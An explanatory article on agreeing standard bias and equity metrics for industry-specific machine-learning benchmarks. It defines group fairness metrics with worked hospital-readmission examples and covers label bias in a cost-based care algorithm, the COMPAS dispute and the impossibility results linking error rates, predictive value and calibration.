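# Standard bias and equity metrics for industry-specific machine-learning benchmarks

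## What a consensus metric set is and who proposed it

A consensus metric set is the short list of measures that an industry agrees every benchmark in its field will report. A benchmark is a fixed set of data, tasks and scoring rules that researchers and buyers use to compare machine-learning models, which are software that learns patterns from past data and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Most benchmarks score accuracy, but a benchmark for one industry, such as hospital care or lending, can also score whether a model is fair to different groups of people. Its results are comparable with those of other benchmarks only if the industry has agreed on what to measure.

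Two vendors might pitch competing tools to the same hospital in Maryland. Both tools predict which patients will return within 30 days of going home, so that staff can give extra help to those most likely to return. One uses the HOSPITAL score, a short points system. The other uses a much longer formula from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a US government health agency, with weights refitted to local patients. Each vendor says its tool treats Black and White patients more fairly than the other does, and cites a number to support the claim.

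The vendors are fictional, but the numbers come from *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024), which compared these tools and others on 10.6 million discharges from Maryland and Florida. In Maryland, the false-positive rate (the share of patients not readmitted whom the tool had flagged as high risk) differed between Black and White patients by 2 percentage points for the HOSPITAL score and 4 for the CMS formula. The false-negative rate (the share of readmitted patients whom the tool had not flagged) differed by 7 points for the HOSPITAL score and 5 for the CMS formula. These gaps don't show how many readmissions each tool missed overall, which may matter most to the hospital. The HOSPITAL score missed 73% of readmissions and the CMS formula missed 29%, but the CMS formula also had a higher false-positive rate, 32% against 10%.

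Wang and colleagues noted that no agreed quantitative method existed for routinely checking deployed models for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reports that many hospitals check anyway. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 74% had evaluated at least some of their models for bias and 57% had evaluated all or most of them, up from 44% a year earlier. The published figures are not broken down by bias metric, so a customer of either vendor could count as having evaluated its models.

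### The vocabulary

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, use "evaluation" for any systematic assessment of a model's behaviour in context, and reserve "benchmark" for a standardised evaluation that allows comparison across models and over time. An evaluation dimension is a quality that a benchmark is meant to measure, such as accuracy, bias or equity. A metric is a formula that turns a model's outputs into a number for one dimension. The same dimension can have several competing metrics, such as the vendors' two error rates. Most bias metrics require a tester to group people by a sensitive attribute, such as sex, age or ethnicity.

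The word "bias" is ambiguous. Statisticians use it for any systematic error, and *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) defines it that way in a glossary for clinicians. In work on fairness, it more often means a systematic disadvantage to a group of people. A model can have one kind of bias without the other. According to Wang and colleagues' figures, the refitted CMS formula overstated readmission rates in Maryland by about 3 percentage points for both Black and White patients, which is clearly a statistical bias but not obviously a disadvantage to either group.

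Equality means treating everyone identically, whereas equity means treating people according to their needs and starting points. Starting breast-cancer screening at 40 for everyone is equal, but Chakradeo and colleagues cite US research in which Black patients would have to start years earlier than White patients for screening to detect cancer at similar rates, so an equitable rule would set different ages. *Strategies to Improve the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Equity* quotes the World Health Organization's definition of health equity, which likewise includes special attention to those at greatest risk of poor health.

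Most fairness metrics compare some rate between groups and treat a difference of zero as ideal, so they measure equality. An equity metric also needs information about which groups are already worse off. One attempt is HEAL, a framework that scores how far a model's performance favours groups with worse health. *Economic, ethical, and regulatory dimensions of artificial intelligence in healthcare* summarises results in which the score was 92.1% for subgroups by sex and 0.0% for older adults with skin conditions other than cancer.

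The distinction affects how to interpret the higher false-positive rate that both readmission tools had for Black patients. Black patients in the data also had more chronic illness and longer stays, and Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the false positives were people who needed to come back but did not get care. A hospital that equalised the rates by flagging fewer Black patients would take help away from the sicker group.

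### The proposal

Luo, Han and Liu (2023) argue for settling these matters industry by industry in *Machine Learning's Own Industrial Revolution*, an essay mostly about production. They say machine learning is still a handicraft because developers build systems one at a time and waste effort rewriting published methods for a different software framework. They want something closer to Ford's assembly line, a network of standard, interchangeable modules that many organisations can build and combine. Benchmarks are one part of that network.

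They base their argument about benchmarks on what industries need. A general benchmark rewards a better average result, whereas a drug company depends on its best results. It wants as many good drug candidates as possible, quickly, and with the best chance of reaching clinical development. In health care, many diseases have no public benchmark. Specialised benchmarks would fill such gaps, but they would have to score a growing list of objectives at once. The authors give bias and equity as examples of dimensions an application may come to need. They therefore want evaluation to be modular, so that developers can add or replace a dataset or metric without rewriting the rest. To keep results reproducible while the modules change, they want each industry to standardise "a consensus set of evaluation dimensions".

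Luo and colleagues model their approach on aircraft inspection, which is specialised because inspectors use different checks for different types of aeroplane, modular because they test parts separately, and standardised because everything has to meet aviation standards. They would similarly divide benchmarking into unit tests, which examine one component, and integration tests, which examine the components working together. For a readmission tool, a unit test might compare the risk score's error rates between groups, and an integration test might follow the whole path from score to phone call to check who got help.

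They also want impartial outside inspectors, each expert in particular modules of one field, to label the quality of datasets and other components, much as filling stations label petrol regular or premium. The labels could also warn of bias or known failures.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lends independent support to choosing metrics industry by industry. It lists differences in context as one reason public evaluators rarely score fairness, since a metric that works for a hiring tool may not suit a diagnostic one. Agreement should be easier within an industry because it is a narrower context than AI as a whole.

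Luo and colleagues ask for consensus on dimensions, but a consensus metric set also has to name formulas. Their essay includes a table defining nine metrics for computational efficiency, from model size to energy consumption, but it defines none for bias or equity. They expect industry associations and governing bodies to write standards for such things as data formats and annotation, though they don't describe how members of those bodies would reach agreement.

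The aircraft analogy understates how much this omission matters. Engineers who load a wing until it breaks agree that it broke, even if they disagree about the safety margin. But two hospitals can accept every number in Wang and colleagues' results and still disagree about which tool is fair.

Separate tests can also miss interactions between the dimensions, so a buyer who sees only the privacy module can see an improvement while fairness and accuracy get worse. In experiments on face images by Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), which Stanford HAI summarises, a training method that protects privacy reduced fairness and cut accuracy by up to 33 percentage points in some configurations.

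### Layers of agreement

"The industry agrees on fairness" can mean at least five different things.

| Layer | What people settle | The question for a readmission tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | Which quality to assess | Bias, equity or both? |
| Formula | Which metric represents it | The gap in false positives or in false negatives? |
| Groups and data | Whom to compare, and on which cases | By race only, or also by income? On whose patients? |
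| Reporting format | What to publish, and in what detail | Every group's rate, or only the gap? |
| Pass mark | Which value is acceptable | Is a gap of 2 points small enough? |

A field can agree on one layer without agreeing on the next. Medicine has partly agreed on the dimension. Chakradeo and colleagues describe fairness reporting as a mandatory part of developing clinical prediction models, as the TRIPOD+AI guideline emphasises, but they also call fairness complex and subjective, and their glossary lists five separately named criteria for it. Organisations can also use the same name for a dimension but define it differently. The World Health Organization defines health equity as the absence of unfair and avoidable differences between groups. The Health AI Partnership, in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, defines it as the best attainable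 health for everyone, regardless of group. A tool that improved every group's health by the same amount would count as progress under the partnership's definition but would not reduce the differences between groups that concern the World Health Organization.

The right metric depends on which harm people most want to prevent. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* gives the example of an emergency department where some ethnic groups wait much longer than others for a bed. Such a department has reason to insist on calibration, so that a given risk score corresponds to the same chance of admission in every group. A department worried about sending sick people home has more reason to insist on low false-negative rates in every group.

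Even if both vendors and the hospital agree to use the false-negative gap between Black and White patients, which model has the smaller gap can depend on the data. In Maryland, the gap was 5 points for the CMS formula and 7 for the HOSPITAL score. In Florida, it was 13 points for the CMS formula and 12 for the HOSPITAL score, although the CMS weights were refitted in each state.

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, show the same dependence in a language model. They gave one model prompts about men and women, Christian and Muslim, in four occupations, and counted stereotyped keywords in what it wrote. Only the prompts differed between the two tests. At a threshold of 5%, the model failed for all four groups when asked to continue a story and for none when asked to write a personnel memo.

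As a remedy, they propose "Fairness Cards", a reporting format in which developers disclose their prompts, groups, metrics and scoring methods, and how they counted the model's refusals to answer. Developers could adopt the format now without first agreeing on a formula, so people need not settle the layers in order. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, take a similar approach to systems that serve many purposes. They argue that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for such systems, and instead specify the processes that providers and deployers should follow.

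A reporting format is a weaker agreement than a pass mark and much easier for firms to join, because a firm that publishes a gap risks embarrassment but may have to withdraw a product if it has promised to keep the gap below a limit. Wang and colleagues raise another objection to strict limits. They think it is too restrictive to demand mathematical equality from models built on imperfect health data, since equalizing the rates can reduce accuracy and may increase bias against other groups. They would use the gaps to choose the less biased of the available models.

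### How much developers report

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models rarely disclose results on a common set of safety and responsibility benchmarks. Stanford HAI compared what developers had published for seven prominent models of 2025. Almost all had results on the same few capability tests, but most results were missing for nine tests of safety and responsibility. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, which include a fairness test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Stanford HAI points out that developers do test internally.

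Stanford HAI also concludes that the standardised data needed to track fairness over time does not exist. Outside testers provide only some of it. HELM Safety, a public test suite, runs BBQ on many models, but its headline score averages BBQ with tests on other topics, such as self-harm and harassment, so the score can rise even if bias does not fall.

Reuel and colleagues looked at a larger sample of 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. They graded the detail of each on a scale from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. They also found that developers had come to report less on bias. Meta, for instance, gave detailed results for its early models but only vague mentions for its most recent one. The decline was not steady,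 however. The average score for bias fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rose to 1.09 in the third, based on only 11 models. The grades also measure how fully a test was described, so a poor test can still score well.

The accompanying interviews suggest why these figures are low. One academic or independent interviewee said that bias depends so much on context that no evaluations for it exist. A company interviewee said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that the company played it down. Better metrics would address the problem of context but would do little to change the political climate.

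Newer documents show at least one developer reporting bias results regularly. A model card that Anthropic published in June 2026 has a section on BBQ, and in September 2026 Anthropic listed "bias and integrity" among its standard evaluations for Claude Mythos 5.1. The June card puts BBQ under the same heading as a test of political bias. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), political bias concerns whether the model treats opposing political views with equal depth and quality, which is different from whether it disadvantages a group of patients or borrowers.

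Research within a single industry is no further along. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review of 121 studies on care for the seriously ill, found that 105 of them (86.8%) did not mention equity. Only 8 reported performance by subgroup or took steps against bias, and those 8 did not all use the same metrics. Agarwal and colleagues (2022) reported the C-statistic, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, separately by race and sex. Colacci and colleagues (2025) reported sensitivity and specificity, the shares of positive and negative cases that a model gets right, for groups that included homeless people and residents of poorer neighbourhoods. A hospital could not tell from these results which model is fairer.

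## Fairness metrics for predictions and how each is computed

Testers compute most fairness metrics from four counts, which they get by comparing a model's decisions with what actually happened. Suppose a hospital uses a readmission model to decide which patients to offer extra help. It has 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B. In group A, 500 patients will return within 30 days, and in group B, 200 will. The base rate, meaning the share of a group that truly has the outcome, is therefore 50% in A and 20% in B. (For simplicity, assume that the help does not change who returns.)

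A patient the model flags is a true positive if they return and a false positive if they don't. A patient it doesn't flag is a false negative if they return and a true negative if they don't. A confusion matrix is a table of the number of patients in each of these four groups, and the usual rates are fractions calculated from those counts.

| Quantity | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
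| True positives (TP) | count | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives (FN) | count | 100 | 40 |
| False positives (FP) | count | 100 | 160 |
| True negatives (TN) | count | 400 | 640 |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.50 |

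The true-positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of returning patients whom the model flags. It equals 1 minus the false-negative rate. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who return.

The model has the same true-positive and false-positive rates in both groups, but it flags a smaller share of group B, and only half of those flags are correct. Group B's positive predictive value (PPV) is lower because more of its members will not return. The model wrongly flags 20% of the 800 who will not return, which is 160 people, the same number it flags correctly.

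### Three questions that sort the metrics

A tester could call this model fair or unfair depending on which row they compare, and there are many other metrics to choose from. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, count more than two dozen proposed definitions of fairness, most of them from outside health research. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 metrics relevant to medicine. They searched five databases for English-language work from 2014 to October 2024, screened 820 records and kept 19 articles, then added 23 more by following up references. Only 19 of the 63 metrics were developed specifically for health care.

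Matos and colleagues sort the metrics by three questions. The first is whether the labels can be accepted as truth. A label is the recorded outcome that a tester checks a prediction against, such as whether a patient returned. If the records reflect unequal access to care, a tester may want a metric that does not use labels. The second question is whether to judge a score or a decision. Many models output a probability, and the hospital picks a threshold, such as 30%, above which the output counts as a yes. The third question, which applies only to metrics that use labels, is which kind of performance to compare.

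| Uses labels? | Judges | Performance compared | Metrics found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Score | None | 8 | Mean score parity |
| No | Decision | None | 7 | Statistical parity |
| Yes | Score | Ranking of patients by risk | 12 | AUROC parity |
| Yes | Score | Calibration | 5 | Equal calibration |
| Yes | Score | Overall closeness to the outcome | 5 | Brier score parity |
| Yes | Decision | Part of the confusion matrix | 18 | Equal opportunity |
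| Yes | Decision | The whole confusion matrix | 7 | Accuracy gap |
| Yes | Decision | Clinical usefulness | 1 | Subgroup net benefit |

Of the 63 metrics, 48 depend on labels and 33 depend on a threshold. Matos and colleagues attribute both majorities to such metrics being easier to compute. That is doubtful for labels, since a selection rate needs less data than a true-positive rate. Developers more likely use label-based metrics because they already have labels from training the model and use them to measure accuracy.

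### Metrics that do not use labels

The formulas below use Gao and colleagues' notation. A is a person's group, Y is the outcome (1 if it happens), S is the model's score and D is the decision (1 for a yes). P(D = 1 | A = a) is the probability of a yes for someone in group a.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

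The example model fails because it selects 50% of group A and 32% of group B. Testers can report this gap as a difference of 18 percentage points or as a ratio, 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64, called the disparate-impact ratio. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) takes the ratio from a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline and counts a value of 0.8 or lower as disparate impact.

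The ratio depends on which group's rate is the denominator. Feldman and colleagues always divide by the majority group's rate, whereas the regulation, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), compares each group with the group that has the highest rate. If an employer hires 25% of women and 15% of men, and most applicants are men, Feldman and colleagues' ratio is 1.67, which is not flagged, while the regulation's ratio is 0.60.

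Choosing between a ratio and a difference can also change whether a result counts as fair. KenSci's *Healthcare-specific tools for bias analysis* gives a "fair" range of 0.8 to 1.2 for ratios and -0.1 to 0.1 for differences. If a programme selects 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference of 0.01 is within the fair range, but the ratio of 0.5 is not. If a tester instead compares the shares of people turned down, the ratio is 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.99, which passes.

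*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to statistical parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen unintentionally if the lender has little data on one of the groups. Second, a perfect model fails it whenever base rates differ. In the hospital example, a model that made no mistakes would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B, giving a ratio of 0.40, which is worse than the flawed model's 0.64.

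Medical researchers seldom use statistical parity because some diseases are more common in one group than another. Gao and colleagues give the example of multiple sclerosis, which is more common in women, so a good model should flag more women. The metric is still useful for checking whether a model labels one group high-risk more often than anyone can explain. It can also show when removing a sensitive attribute from a model's inputs fails to narrow the gap between groups. In a study by Ravindranath and colleagues, summarised by Matos and colleagues, models predicted which glaucoma patients would need surgery. The gap between the sexes was 0.134 without sex as an input and 0.038 with it.

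Conditional statistical parity allows for legitimate differences between groups. It requires equal selection rates among people who share some relevant factor L:

P(D = 1 | L = l, A = a) = P(D = 1 | L = l, A = b)

Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B had also been in hospital the year before, and that the model flags 80% of those patients and 20% of everyone else, regardless of group. It would still flag 50% of A and 32% of B overall, but would satisfy conditional parity exactly.

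*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision-maker who chooses the factor can game the metric, and recommends leaving the choice to domain experts or legal officers. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, use the example of defendants with the same number of prior convictions. They present the metric as an improvement on forbidding a model to use race, because it is hard to find features uncorrelated with race and a ban does not necessarily reduce racial disparities. The chosen factor can still be biased. Kusner and Loftus (2020) note in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that a person's record of past offences can reflect biased policing.

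### Metrics that compare decisions with outcomes

Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that a perfect model always passes. Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

In lending, Y = 1 means that a person would repay, so people who would repay must have the same chance of getting a loan in every group. The metric sets no requirement for people who would default. Equalised odds adds one by also requiring equal false-positive rates:

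P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The hospital model passes both, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in each group. Mathematically, equalised odds is conditional statistical parity with the true outcome as the legitimate factor. It therefore allows any difference in selection rates that comes from a difference in recorded outcomes.

Health researchers have used both metrics. Gao and colleagues describe a study of chest X-ray models that used equal opportunity because a missed diagnosis delays treatment. The models missed disease more often in several under-served groups, such as Hispanic women. A study of rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments used equalised odds instead, because false negatives left patients without proper monitoring and false positives led to unnecessary tests.

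Neither metric measures how well a model predicts. Hardt and colleagues note that a model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalised odds. If the hospital flagged nobody, both rates would be zero in both groups. A benchmark therefore has to report the rates as well as the gaps.

Predictive parity reverses the condition. It starts from the people whom the model flagged and requires the same share of them to have the outcome in each group:

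P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

The hospital model fails predictive parity, with PPVs of 0.80 for group A and 0.50 for group B. A nurse can be fairly confident that a flagged patient from group A will return, but only half of flagged patients from group B do. Staff might reasonably start to ignore flags for group B. A low PPV can also burden flagged patients. Gao and colleagues cite a readmission model whose unequal PPVs across age groups could mean unnecessary interventions and stress for elderly patients.

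The same model thus satisfies equalised odds but fails both statistical parity and predictive parity. When base rates differ, such conflicts are unavoidable except in special cases. Neher and Wolfson (2026) conclude in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* that the choice of metric must depend on the clinical use and the type of disparity at issue.

Some metrics combine all four counts into one number, and the simplest is the accuracy gap. The hospital model is right for 800 of the 1,000 people in each group, so its accuracy gap is zero. But the 200 mistakes in each group differ in kind. The model misses 100 patients and raises 100 false alarms in group A, while in group B it misses 40 patients and raises 160 false alarms.

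Subgroup net benefit is the only metric in the review that measures clinical usefulness. It counts correct flags as gains and false alarms as losses:

Net benefit = TPR × base rate − FPR × (1 − base rate) × w

The weight w is the odds at the decision threshold, so it is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 0.25 for a threshold of 20%. With a weight of 1, the hospital model's net benefit is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 in group A and 0.16 − 0.16 = 0 in group B, where using the model is no better than flagging nobody. With a weight of 0.25, the net benefit is 0.375 in group A and 0.12 in group B, so both groups benefit. Net benefit is naturally lower where fewer people have the outcome, so the gap between groups may not be due to the model alone.

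The metric is more informative for comparing models within one group. Matos and colleagues describe a study by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues that used it on models predicting type 2 diabetes in 477,558 people in the UK. Including ethnicity as a predictor increased the net benefit for Asian and Black people.

### Metrics that judge the score

A decision metric holds only for one threshold. If the hospital gets funding for more nurses and lowers its threshold, every rate in the table changes. This is a reason to evaluate the score itself in a benchmark that serves many hospitals.

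Calibration by group requires a score to mean what it says in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every group a and every score s

Calibration requires the predicted risk to match the observed rate in every group. Among people with a score of 30%, for example, 30% should have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. A weaker version, which Gao and colleagues call test fairness, requires only that people with the same score have the same observed rate in all groups. A tool that overstates risk by the same amount in every group fails calibration but can pass test fairness.

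Calibration matters most where doctors act on fixed risk thresholds. Matos and colleagues give the example of heart disease, for which clinical guidelines recommend interventions based on thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. If a score understates risk in one group, some people in that group miss treatment they should get.

To measure calibration, testers usually sort people into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share who had the outcome. The average size of these gaps is the expected calibration error, which testers can compare between groups. Matos and colleagues report that this metric is commonly criticized because it depends on how testers draw the bins and treats overestimates and underestimates alike. If a model overstated risk by 5 points throughout group A and understated it by 5 points throughout group B, both groups would have the same calibration error,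 although only group B would go undertreated. A plot of predicted against observed risk for each group would show that the errors run in opposite directions.

AUROC parity compares how well the model ranks people. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a plot of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half:

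AUROC in group a = P(S₁ > S₀ | A = a) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀ | A = a)

Here S₁ is the score of the person with the outcome and S₀ is the score of the person without it, both from group a. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If the hospital model outputs only a flag, its AUROC is 0.80 in both groups, so the model passes.

Testers report AUROC parity as a difference or a ratio. Byrd and colleagues used a ratio to evaluate a commercial tool from Epic, a medical-records software supplier, that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. According to Matos and colleagues, the ratio was above 1.00 for most groups and 0.93 for patients of unknown ethnicity. Matos and colleagues also point out that a fall in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80 may have very different clinical consequences from an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.60.

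AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halved every score in group B, the group's AUROC would not change, but far fewer of its members would reach the threshold for treatment. A benchmark therefore needs to report calibration alongside AUROC.

The names of these metrics don't reliably indicate their formulas. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use "predictive equality" for equal false-positive rates and note that some researchers call calibration "predictive parity". KenSci lists both an "equal opportunity difference" and an "equal odds difference", which share the initials EOD. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), EOD means the gap in true-positive rates. Matos and colleagues had to check how one "discrimination index" worked before identifying it as a comparison of F1 scores, a measure of accuracy. A consensus metric set therefore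 has to specify the formula, the reference group and any threshold.

### Individual and counterfactual fairness

All the metrics so far compare groups, as do 61 of the 63 in the review. A model can satisfy them and still treat a particular person badly. Individual fairness therefore requires similar people to get similar predictions. In Gao and colleagues' version, the distance between any two people's scores must be smaller than the distance between the people themselves.

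The distance between two people is hard to define. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a 60-year-old with diabetes is closer to a 70-year-old with diabetes or to a 60-year-old without it. The researchers who proposed individual fairness left the definition to experts in each field, and Gao and colleagues say that health care still has no agreed standard. Without one, two benchmarks could both report individual fairness but measure different things. Many characteristics also vary with race or sex, so a distance measure that uses them can reintroduce discrimination.

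Counterfactual fairness requires that a prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. Kusner and Loftus give the example of testing whether a visa system would have approved an applicant if they had been Christian. This test requires a causal model, a map of which characteristics influence which others, because religion may affect other facts about the applicant that would stay the same if the tester changed only the religion on the form. Different causal models can fit the same data equally well, so the right one cannot be determined from a benchmark's dataset.

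Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness*, argue that counterfactual comparisons are difficult in medicine because changing a patient from female to male while holding everything else constant may produce a "phantom" who could hardly exist. They find such comparisons more plausible for hiring. Matos and colleagues excluded metrics that require counterfactual predictions, so their count does not show how common such metrics are.

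Group metrics need much less information. Hardt and colleagues call them "oblivious" because a tester needs only each person's group, outcome and prediction. A benchmark can compute them for any vendor's model without seeing how it works, which probably explains much of their popularity. But Hardt and colleagues also proved that two situations with different causes can produce identical data, even if most people would call one fair and the other unfair.

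### When the label is wrong

Comparing error rates between groups makes sense when the labels are reliable. Matos and colleagues give the example of a model that helps doctors decide which men need a prostate biopsy. The label is the biopsy result, which is a reliable record of whether a man has cancer. Even then, the comparison may not reveal that some groups have less access to testing.

Other labels are only stand-ins for what people care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. It did not use race as an input.

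Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A tester who used cost as the ground truth would have found little evidence of bias.

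However, Black patients were sicker than White patients at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8. The health system spent about $1,801 less a year per Black patient than per White patient with the same number of conditions, so a score that accurately predicted cost underestimated Black patients' need relative to White patients'. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

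Statistical parity would not have revealed the problem earlier, although Matos and colleagues suggest that a metric that doesn't use labels might have. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those whom the algorithm selected automatically. It therefore selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients, which counts as favouring them under statistical parity. Conditional statistical parity could have exposed the bias, but only if the tester had chosen the number of chronic conditions as the legitimate factor. That requires health data, which the tester could equally have used as a better label.

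Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the label matters by training three new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the label reduced accuracy modestly. The patients ranked highest by the total cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those ranked highest by the chronic conditions model.

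A benchmark with cost as its only label would pass this bias on to every metric that uses the label, and developers who improved their scores would be better at predicting the wrong outcome. With a second outcome, such as chronic conditions, testers could check one label against the other. Such a check need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the AEquity method could identify the least biased of the same three outcomes from 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available.

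The algorithm's manufacturer repeated Obermeyer and colleagues' analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the label to an index that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

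## Why fairness metrics cannot all be satisfied at once

Even when everyone accepts the labels, a model usually can't achieve parity on every metric. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool from Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. US courts have used such tools in decisions about pre-trial release and parole, and in some states in sentencing.

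### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Its article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters matched scores from Broward County, Florida, with later criminal records. They counted any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

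| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (scored above 4) | 59% | 35% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, because about the same share of higher-risk defendants in each group reoffended. Both calculations were right, and ProPublica's tables contain the numbers for both.

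Northpointe took the view of a judge who sees a high score and wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica responded from the perspective of defendants whom the tool had wrongly classified as future criminals.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calculated how much the false-positive gap could lengthen those defendants' sentences. If a high-risk score adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average difference between groups, among people who would not reoffend, is that amount multiplied by the gap. With COMPAS's gap of 21 percentage points, adding 12 months for a high score would lengthen the sentences of Black defendants who would not reoffend by about two and a half months more on average. The calculation doesn't apply to the hospital's readmission model, where a flag brings extra help and the worse mistake is to miss someone.

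### One equation links the rates

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's result made ProPublica's almost inevitable. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The model correctly flags TPR × p × N of them and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N. Since the PPV is the share of flags that are correct, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Therefore:

[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

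Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

A developer can change a model's PPV, TPR and FPR, but the base rate comes from the data. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and the same nonzero TPR, their FPRs must differ unless the model produces no false positives in either group.

If COMPAS had had its overall PPV of 61.4% and its overall TPR of 62.6% in both groups, the identity implies that its false-positive rate would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants, a gap of 16 points instead of 21.

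The same thing happens in the hospital example, where the model has equal error rates but unequal PPVs. The table compares that model with two attempts to fix group B's results.

| | Group A | Group B now | Group B with A's PPV | Group B with A's selection rate, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.375 |
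| PPV | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

To raise group B's PPV to 0.80 without missing more patients, the developer would have to cut the group's false alarms from 160 to 40. That would be an improvement, but group B's FPR would fall to 0.05 while group A's stayed at 0.20, so the model would no longer satisfy equalised odds. The gap in selection rates would also widen from 18 to 30 percentage points.

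To equalize selection rates, the hospital would have to flag 500 people in group B, where only 200 will return. Even a model that found all 200 would wrongly flag 300 others, so group B's PPV could not exceed 0.40.

### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no decisions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It uses three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same for people who don't. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

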